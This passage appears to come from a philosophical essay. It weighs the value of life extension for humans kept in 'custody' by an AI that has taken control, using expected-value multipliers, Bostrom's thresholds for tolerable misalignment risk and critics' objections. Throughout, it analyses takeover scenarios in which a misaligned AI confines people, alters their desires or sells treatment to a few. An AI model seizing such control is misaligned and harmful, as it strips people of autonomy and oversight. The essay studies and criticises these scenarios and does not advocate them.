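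The rate at which memories fade isn't fixed by nature. Gustafsson and Kosonen think people would have a reason to let old memories go. At each stage of life, people want to remember that stage during the next one, but they have less reason to care whether they will still remember the distant past, and they need room for new knowledge. An AI that controlled people's brains could make them forget faster, or give them far better memories than anyone has now.

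### Boredom

Bernard Williams objected that a very long life would become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a 342-year-old character in a play by Karel Čapek. *Life Is Good*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, recounts that she has lost interest in everything and refuses the elixir that would give her another 300 years.

Williams thought her boredom was inevitable. He argued that people need *categorical desires*, such as wanting to finish a book, which give them a reason to go on living. Wanting a dentist to fix a tooth is different, because it matters only if they are going to be alive anyway. What people want depends on their character, and someone with a fixed character can enjoy only a limited range of experiences and will eventually have had them all. If their character changes so that new things interest them, they may avoid boredom, but the future no longer satisfies the desires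 that made them want to survive. Greene notes that the argument applies to any life long enough to use up those experiences, including a finite one.

John Martin Fischer argues that many pleasures don't run out. People can enjoy good food, music, art and sex again and again if they leave enough time in between. A person can finish a particular book only once, but won't tire of dinner with friends in the same way. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also distinguish desires about oneself from desires about other people. Wanting a child to be happy is a desire about someone else, and it can last as long as there is a child to care about.

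Greene replies more generally that boredom depends on how repetitive life seems, which depends on memory. Someone who has forgotten a meal can enjoy it as if for the first time, so a person whose memories fade at the normal rate might live indefinitely without finding life repetitive. Doctors already treat depression by acting on the brain, and people don't generally think this turns the patient into someone else. If boredom also has a physical basis, sufficiently advanced medicine could treat it too.

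The replies to Williams refute his claim that boredom is inevitable. Faster forgetting would make Ana less bored, but it would also weaken her connection to her future self. A treatment that changed only her mood, not her memory, would avoid this trade-off. In custody, she would also have to trust the AI to treat her boredom without making her content with things she had good reason to dislike.

Temperament probably matters more than any of these arguments. Thomas Nagel couldn't imagine becoming bored with life and wondered whether Williams was simply more easily bored. Larry Temkin, who worries that a very long life would be tedious, says he has heard his favourite rock music from the 1960s and 1970s too often to enjoy it much, and Gustafsson and Kosonen recommend that he try some new music. Temkin also admits that everyone's views on the subject are speculative.

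If boredom did set in, its effect on the total would depend on when it began. Suppose Ana enjoys 300 more years and every year after that is neither good nor bad. Allowing for the chance that she dies sooner, the cure is then worth 270 good years on average, and the ratio is 6.8. Even if Williams were right about nearly everyone, the gain would still be several times larger than without a cure.

A related worry is that people value things only because time is short. Leon Kass doubted that extra years would benefit people much or that having to die is bad for them, but *Life extension and the burden of mortality* (2014) finds nothing substantial in his case against life-extending technology. Samuel Scheffler's version concerns people who can never die, but half of the people with Ana's prospects would die within 970 years. Deadlines can also come from things other than death, as they do for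 a professor Greene imagines with 50 years left on a contract. Greene also cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny's remark that small children care intensely about many things without much idea that they will die.

### The quality of a year in custody

The calculations above leave out the quality weight q, which is 1 for an ordinary year today and 0 for a year no better than being dead. With discounting, the value of a life is q/(m + ρ). As before, q affects the multiplier only if the cure changes q.

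A cure would improve health, which matters most to people who are already old. A 60-year-old can expect 22 more years, eight of them in poor health. If a year in poor health is worth half a healthy one, those 22 years are worth 18 healthy years, and good health throughout would make the average year about a fifth better. Abundance could improve the average year much more. Bostrom considers futures in which a year is twice or even ten times as good as one now, but he assumes a superintelligence that works as its developers intended. People in custody might get the same wealth, or only enough to keep them alive.

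If a year in custody is twice as good with the cure as without it, the ratio rises from 35 to 70 with no discounting, and from 1.8 to 3.6 at a 3% discount rate. But if the AI would have made people rich whether or not it cured them, the wealth raises the value of life both with and without the cure and doesn't change the ratio.

Lost autonomy, confinement and altered desires are the main things that could lower q. How much they lower it depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about. The table gives rough judgements for four kinds of custody.

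| Life in custody | If only experiences matter | If getting what one wants matters | If freedom and truth matter in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and rich, with no say over the AI | Above 1 | Above 1, unless people badly want control | Possibly below 1 |
| A pleasant simulation that people take for reality | Above 1 | Lower, since many wishes only seem to come true | Low, perhaps 0 |
| A comfortable enclosure that nobody can leave | About 1, or less if people feel trapped | Below 1 for anyone who wants to leave | Below 1 |
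| An ordinary life, with desires altered to fit it | Above 1 if people feel happier | High by the new desires, low by the old | Low |

The simulation resembles Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Most readers say they wouldn't plug in. As Greene points out, Nozick concluded only that life outside the machine is better, even if life inside is more pleasant. He did not claim that life inside is worse than death or worth nothing. Many people who would hate living in a simulation under an AI's control could therefore still prefer it to extinction.

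People may also underestimate how much a life more restricted than their own is worth to the person living it. The hospital patients who would give up at most one month in twelve in exchange for excellent health were rating a year of their lives at eleven twelfths of a year in excellent health or better, and those close to them expected a lower rating. Someone born into a free country might likewise underestimate life under custody.

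Contentment in custody would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong. McMahan describes a woman with spina bifida whose condition has shaped her work, her marriage and her values. She may have no reason to regret the condition, because she cares about the people and projects in her life, and most of them would be missing from a life without it. After two centuries in custody, people could be equally attached to lives the AI had chosen for them. If it had also altered their desires, their satisfaction would show only that the alteration had worked.

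A long enough life can look acceptable even at a very low q. Without discounting, 1,400 years at a quality of 0.03 are worth 42 ordinary years, slightly more than Ana would get from 40 years at full quality. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept conclusions of this kind. Their argument starts with the 40 good years and adds 1,360 that are barely worth living, say at 0.001 each. This seems to make her life no worse, and brings the total to about 41.4. Spreading the welfare evenly over the whole life while raising the total to 42 then seems to be an improvement. If both judgments are right, 1,400 years at 0.03 are better than 40 years at full quality.

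Someone who rejects this conclusion has to deny one of the steps or hold that no number of drab years can make up for the loss of very good ones. If the second view is right, Ana can learn very little from a multiplier of 35 until she knows what the years would be like. The trade is also much less tempting if she discounts future years. At 3%, the 1,400 years would need a quality of at least 0.56 to match 40 ordinary years.

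If q is negative, each added year increases the loss. Suppose Ana enjoys her first 300 years, and every later year is as bad as those were good. If she has to stay alive, her expected total is 270 good years minus 1,130 bad ones, or −860. If she can choose to die when life turns bad, her expected total is 270. A secure right to die therefore limits her loss to what she suffers before using it. *Is death bad?* (2018) treats the choice to postpone death, rather than compulsory immortality, as the good thing. In custody, the right would be secure only if the AI could neither withdraw it nor alter Ana so that she never wanted to use it.

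## The expected gain and the ranking of custody and extinction

Someone whom an AI spares might get 1,400 more years of life, or only the 40 she would have had anyway. Let p be the chance, once she is in custody, that she gets a long life that counts as hers. Let R be the value of that life divided by the value of an ordinary remaining life. If years are equally good in both cases, then

expected multiplier = (1 − p) + pR = 1 + p(R − 1)

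Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10%. If Ana values every year equally, R is 35 and the expected multiplier is 1 + 0.1 × 34, or 4.4, so she can expect 176 years in custody instead of 40. If she discounts future years at 3% a year, R is only 1.8 and the expected multiplier is 1.08, so the same 10% chance makes custody only 8% more valuable to her.

The table gives the multiplier for other values of p. The middle column uses Bostrom's middle estimate of how quickly extra years lose value, with no discounting for time.

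| Chance of a long life (p) | R = 1.8 | R = 14 | R = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 7.5 | 18 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 14 | 35 |

Even a guaranteed cure for ageing wouldn't double what people who discount at 3% gain from surviving, so they have little reason to study the AI's motives or the biology of ageing. For people who don't discount, raising p from 1% to 10% more than triples the multiplier.

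### Willingness, feasibility and identity

For Ana to get a long life, the AI has to be willing to extend her life, a method has to work in time for her, and the person who lives the extra years has to be Ana. If the chances of these are 25%, 50% and 80%, p is 10%. These inputs are illustrative too, and Greenblatt's 30% for a large motivation to keep humans alive is only a loose guide to the 25%.

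The second chance must be conditional on the AI being willing, and the third on it being willing and having a working method. This matters because the three are correlated. An AI that badly wants to help Ana will work harder on a cure and preserve her brain if she dies first. It will also prefer methods that she would accept as survival, such as repairing her own body. An AI that only needs something to sell might settle for a destructive scan.

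Suppose that an AI in control is equally likely to be caring or indifferent, with the following chances.

| | Willing | Works in time | Still Ana | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring AI | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Indifferent AI | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 60% | 33% |

Multiplying the three averages would give 15%, less than half the true figure of 33%. With R at 35, this mistake would cut the expected multiplier from 12 to 6.

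Some correlations lower p instead. If ageing in the brain turns out to be incurable, even a caring AI may be able to offer long lives only through uploading, the method most likely to produce a different person.

The chances are also correlated between people, since everyone in custody depends on the same AI and the same medicine. A p of 10% therefore probably means a 10% chance that nearly everyone gets a long life. It could also mean that the AI sells treatment to the richest tenth of the population and lets the rest die of old age. The expected total is 1.4 trillion life-years either way, but in the first case there is a 90% chance that the actual total is 320 billion and a 10% chance that it is 11 trillion.

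### The longest lives dominate the average

The formula allows for only one kind of long life. If several are possible, each adds its probability multiplied by its length to the expected gain, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of living a million years adds 1,000 expected years. The probabilities in this table are also invented.

| Life in custody | Probability | Years | Expected years added |
|---|---|---|---|
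| Death rates double | 15% | 20 | 3 |
| No new medicine | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| Modest medical gains | 24.9% | 60 | 15 |
| Cure for ageing | 10% | 1,400 | 140 |
| Uploading with very safe backups | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100% | | 1,178 |

The average is 1,178 years, which makes the expected multiplier 29. But Ana has a 90% chance of getting 60 years or less, and the median is 40. The last row accounts for 85% of the average. Without it, the average would be about 178 years and the multiplier about 4.4.

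The last row is also the least understood. It requires an AI that stays reliable for a million years, a scanner that nobody has built and a theory of identity that most philosophers reject. Nobody knows whether its probability is one in a hundred thousand, one in a thousand or one in a hundred. Those probabilities would add 10, 1,000 or 10,000 expected years, so the expected gain depends more on a guess about this scenario than on everything known about medicine.

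The average lifespan may not converge as we include longer and longer possible lives. If each possible lifespan is ten times as long as the one before and half as likely, it adds five times as many expected years, and the average grows without limit. The average converges only if the probabilities fall more than tenfold at each step.

Discounting at 3% solves the problem, because a million years are then worth only 33 years, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of them adds 12 days. The problem remains on Bostrom's middle curve, where a million years are worth about 1,800 ordinary remaining lives. The one-in-a-thousand chance then adds 1.8 to the multiplier, more than the 1.3 added by the 10% chance of 1,400 years.

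A long life can also be terrible. An additional one-in-a-thousand chance of a million years as bad as ordinary years are good would subtract 1,000 years from the expected gain. Whether custody looked better than extinction on average could then depend on which of the two remote possibilities Ana thought slightly more likely.

### Following the average and refusing to

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why the last row is hard to dismiss, even though it is so unlikely. In its example, a woman on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and barely changes the risk, so each looks like a good deal. She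 makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that had less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. A *reckless* ranking favours giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something large enough. A *timid* ranking sometimes permits turning down any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A *non-transitive* ranking can place A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

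Maximising average years of life is reckless. Suppose Ana could choose between two AIs. One would certainly give everybody 1,400 years. The other would have a one-in-500 chance of giving everybody a million years, and would otherwise kill them all immediately. The second offers 2,000 years on average, so if Ana maximised average years, she would have to choose it and would almost certainly die.

Recklessness is also a problem if lives could be endless. If Ana prefers a tiny chance of a long enough finite life to 1,400 certain years, she should prefer the same chance of an endless life even more. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. She would then accept almost certain death for a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever, and only proof that endless life was impossible would change her mind.

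Maximizing expected years of life causes a problem even if every possible life is finite. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of 2 years, a 1/4 chance of 4 years, a 1/8 chance of 8 years and so on. The expected number of years is infinite, so someone who maximizes expected years would prefer a ticket to any lifespan she could win, and whatever she won, she would want to trade it for a new ticket.

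Refusing to follow the average also has drawbacks. One way to refuse is to put an upper limit on how good extra years can be. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone who accepts the limit has to prefer the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

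The limit is even harder to defend for bad years, since the millionth year of misery doesn't seem any less bad than the first. But when someone limits only the good years, the worst kinds of custody dominate her calculation. If no good life can be worth more than 1,000 ordinary years, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million good years adds one year, while the same chance of a million bad years subtracts 1,000.

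Another way to refuse is to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas think the usual version of this rule fails, because any outcome becomes improbable if someone describes it in enough detail. They construct a better version, which sets aside a fixed share of the best and worst outcomes and uses them only to break ties. Setting aside the top and bottom 1% in the table above reduces the multiplier from 29 to 4.2. Setting aside only 0.05% at each end reduces it to 17, and no argument favours one cutoff over the other.

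One chance in a thousand isn't very small. People insure their houses against less likely disasters, and they would be foolish to ignore a risk of that size to their lives. But no evidence supports giving the million-year row a probability of one in a thousand rather than one in 100,000. The multiplier of 4.4 is therefore more useful than 29, provided that anyone who quotes it also mentions the small chance of a far longer life. Using 4.4 doesn't escape the trilemma, but it keeps the weakest guess from dominating the estimate.

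### Prudential longtermism

Gustafsson and Kosonen are more willing to follow the average. *Longtermism* is the view that the expected effects of our actions on the value of the world depend mainly on what happens in the far future. The usual argument for it relies on the enormous number of people who might live then, so it fails if only existing people matter. *Prudential longtermism* is a similar claim about a person's own well-being, and it could be true of people alive today if they might live long enough.

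Gustafsson and Kosonen count everything after the next 100 years as the far future. In their example, a person has 50 years left without a cure for ageing and a life expectancy of 770 years with one. About 94 of the 770 fall within the first century, so around 675 come later. If q is the chance that the cure works for her, she can expect more years after the first century than during it when

675q > 94q + 50(1 − q)

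This is true if q is above 8%. With Bostrom's lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, the threshold is about 3%. At a p of 10%, Ana can expect 46 years within the next century and 130 after it. Most of the expected years she would lose in extinction are therefore more than a century away, even though she will probably not live to see them. As Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge, the result can fail if her connection to her later selves weakens each year.

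They also define a strong version, on which the far future matters overwhelmingly more than the near future. They set the threshold, somewhat arbitrarily, at 10,000 times as many expected years in the far future as in the near future, which requires a life expectancy of about a million years. A cure for ageing falls far short of that, and so does brain preservation, because a revived brain could still suffer a fatal accident.

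The argument for the strong version depends on counting copies. Suppose someone could have one upload that lives for four years. Adding a second that lives for one year seems no worse for her, since the first loses nothing. Giving both uploads three years instead seems better, because the second gains two years and the first loses only one. Two three-year uploads are therefore better for her than one four-year upload. By the same reasoning, a vast number of copies could be worth more to her than any single life. Counting each original person once, by averaging over the copies, blocks the first step of this argument.

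Gustafsson and Kosonen grant that letting unlikely but enormous benefits dominate may look like fanaticism. They answer that people who don't maximise expected utility are open to *money pumps*, series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave a person worse off. This is a good reason to maximise expected utility, but not to equate utility with years of life, because someone whose utility levels off after the first few thousand years can also maximise expected utility.

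They also raise a stranger worry, which they call the prudential doomsday argument. If Ana were going to live for a million years, it would be surprising for her to find herself only 30 years old, because the first 80 years make up only 1/12,500 of such a life. If she treats the present moment as a random draw from her whole life, she should divide the odds of a million-year life relative to an 80-year one by 12,500. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million-year life then adds about a month to her expected life instead of 1,000 years. The divisor grows in proportion to the length of the life, so the heavy tail disappears.

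Gustafsson and Kosonen find the standard replies unsatisfactory. Bostrom, for example, replies that the draw should include other people's moments as well as one's own, but they object that this works only for someone who already knows how long people live on average. Still, everyone who reaches a million has to be 30 first. Ana would be 30 at this stage of either life, so her age is a dubious reason to rule out the longer one.

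Prudential longtermism gives Ana little to do today, because she can wait until she is 100 to start planning for life at 900. Extinction is an exception, because she can't later recover the years she would lose. Gustafsson and Kosonen add that people who accept prudential longtermism should be more willing than other longtermists to take existential risks with AI, because fast progress makes it more likely that a cure comes in time for them.

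### The ranking for presentists

A presentist ranks custody above extinction as long as life in custody is worth living, with or without life extension. Life extension changes the gap between the two, and the gap between each of them and a good future under human control. Suppose that in the good future people cure ageing themselves and everyone now alive lives another 1,400 years.

| | Custody without life extension | Custody with a 10% chance of it | Custody with certain life extension |
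|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained over extinction | 40 | 176 | 1,400 |
| Share of the value of the good future | 3% | 13% | 100% |
| Share if years in the good future are twice as good | 1.4% | 6% | 50% |

Custody without life extension is nearly as bad as extinction by this measure, because people lose 97% of what they could have had. If life extension is certain and the years are equally good, a presentist who counts only life-years would find no loss.

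This affects which risks such a presentist should most want to reduce. If custody means 40 years, making a takeover more survivable by moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to custody adds 0.4 expected years per person. Preventing a takeover by moving one point from custody to the good future adds 13.6, or 34 times as much. If custody means 176 expected years, the figures are 1.8 and 12.2, so prevention still adds more per point, but only seven times as much.

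Custody could even give people more expected years of life than human control. In Bostrom's model, people would live another 540 years on average if humans stayed in control and took 40 years to cure ageing, compared with 1,400 under an AI that cured it at once. Few people would hope for a takeover on that basis, which suggests that a count of life-years omits too much, including freedom, trust in whoever holds power, and anything people want for their descendants.

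### The ranking on impersonal views

On an impersonal view, the size of the future matters most. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million (10<sup>8</sup>) lives. One millionth of a percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, so the claim implies that at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake. If each lasts a century, that is at least 10<sup>18</sup> life-years.

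| | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Existing people live 40 more years each | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Existing people live 1,400 more years each | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Existing people live a million more years each | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| The future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> |

Curing aging for everyone alive today would add about a hundred-thousandth as much life as the future contains. Existing people would each have to live 125 million years to match the future's total.

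The effect of life extension on the gap between custody and extinction therefore depends on how much of that future survives in custody. If all of it does, the gap is about 10<sup>18</sup> life-years and life extension makes almost no difference. If a thousandth of it does, life extension widens the gap by about 1%. If the AI allows no births, only existing people are left, and life extension again multiplies the gap by 35. But custody then loses more than 99.99% of the future, as extinction does, so on an impersonal view the two are almost equally bad and both are far worse than a good future.

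The multiplier matters most to people between these extremes. Suppose someone gives each year of a merely possible person's life a millionth of the weight they give a year of an existing person's life. The future is then worth 10<sup>12</sup> weighted life-years. Existing people's remaining years make up about a quarter of what is at stake if they live for 40 more years, and more than nine tenths if they live for 1,400 more.

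### How much risk of misalignment people could tolerate

Bostrom uses the same two lifespans to work out when launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives people 1,400 years, it raises life expectancy above 40 years when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%. More generally, the threshold is 1 − 1/R, where R is the ratio of the longer lifespan to the shorter. It falls to 44% when R is 1.8, and to 33% if the launch leads only to 60-year lives. One critic called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary and pointed out that a million would favour an immediate launch in nearly every case. The threshold would then be 99.996%.

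In this model, x is the probability of extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%" on his assumptions, because it is far from certain that a misaligned AI would kill everybody. This is the most relevant point in his paper to custody, but it conflates surviving with living longer, which have very different effects.

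Suppose first that a misaligned AI spares half of humanity but extends nobody's life. Launching an AI that is certain to be misaligned then gives people 20 years on average, less than the 40 they have now. A small chance that the AI is aligned could make up the difference, so survival at ordinary lifespans raises the tolerable probability of misalignment from 97.1% to 98.6%. Even if a misaligned AI spared everyone, launching one for certain would only give people the same 40 years they have now.

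Launching an AI that is certain to be misaligned raises life expectancy only if the share of people who survive, s, multiplied by their average remaining life exceeds 40 years. In terms of the multiplier, s × (1 + p(R − 1)) must exceed 1. The table shows how large p must be.

| Share who survive | p needed if R = 35 | p needed if R = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 |
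| 75% | 1% | 42% |
| 50% | 3% | Impossible |
| 25% | 9% | Impossible |
| 10% | 26% | Impossible |

If half of humanity survives, which is close to Greenblatt's average guess, a 3% chance of life extension would make Bostrom's remark true on his simplest model. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, even a 100% chance would not be enough. His remark therefore depends on giving distant years nearly full weight and on the AI being willing to cure the people it spares, which he doesn't discuss.

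### Objections to the thresholds

Haggstrom finds it abhorrent to argue for speed on such grounds. He objects that the paper counts only people alive today, and considers their well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks that anyone planning such a launch should first obtain the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that the paper never mentions consent.

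Bostrom says in the paper that he is leaving the impersonal perspective for later work, and that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Haggstrom calls the first statement a kind of deniability clause and says a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Bostrom responded to similar criticism in an online discussion of the paper. He said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately.

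The objection about preferences also applies to custody. Counting preferences would lower the value of custody relative to human control, because many people want humanity to govern itself, and custody frustrates that wish however long they live. But it could raise the value of custody relative to extinction, because many people also want the world not to end and their children to outlive them, and extinction frustrates both wishes. Consent doesn't distinguish custody from extinction, since nobody agreed to either.

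Another critic in the discussion pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simple model would justify killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% 1,400 years each, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. The critic thought nearly everyone would find this horrifying. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everybody dies, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

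Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, and deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead. He also noted that a lottery gives everyone equal chances but leaves very unequal outcomes. The same is true of outcomes in any takeover that spares and cures a small minority, where the multiplier averaged over the whole population could be very high even though nearly everyone was dead.

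Several critics objected that the model includes no outcome worse than death. One argued that almost aligning an AI would typically leave many people in inescapable servitude. Another participant replied that enslaving people makes no economic sense once machines do everything better, though sadism remains possible. A third pointed out that medicine able to cure every disease could also keep people alive to suffer far more than anyone can now.

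It wouldn't take many such lives to change the answer. Suppose a misaligned AI spares half of humanity, p is 10% and R is 35. Life expectancy after the launch is then 88 years, more than twice what it is now. If a third of the long lives are as bad as the others are good, the average falls to the equivalent of 41 good years, and the advantage over never launching is almost gone.
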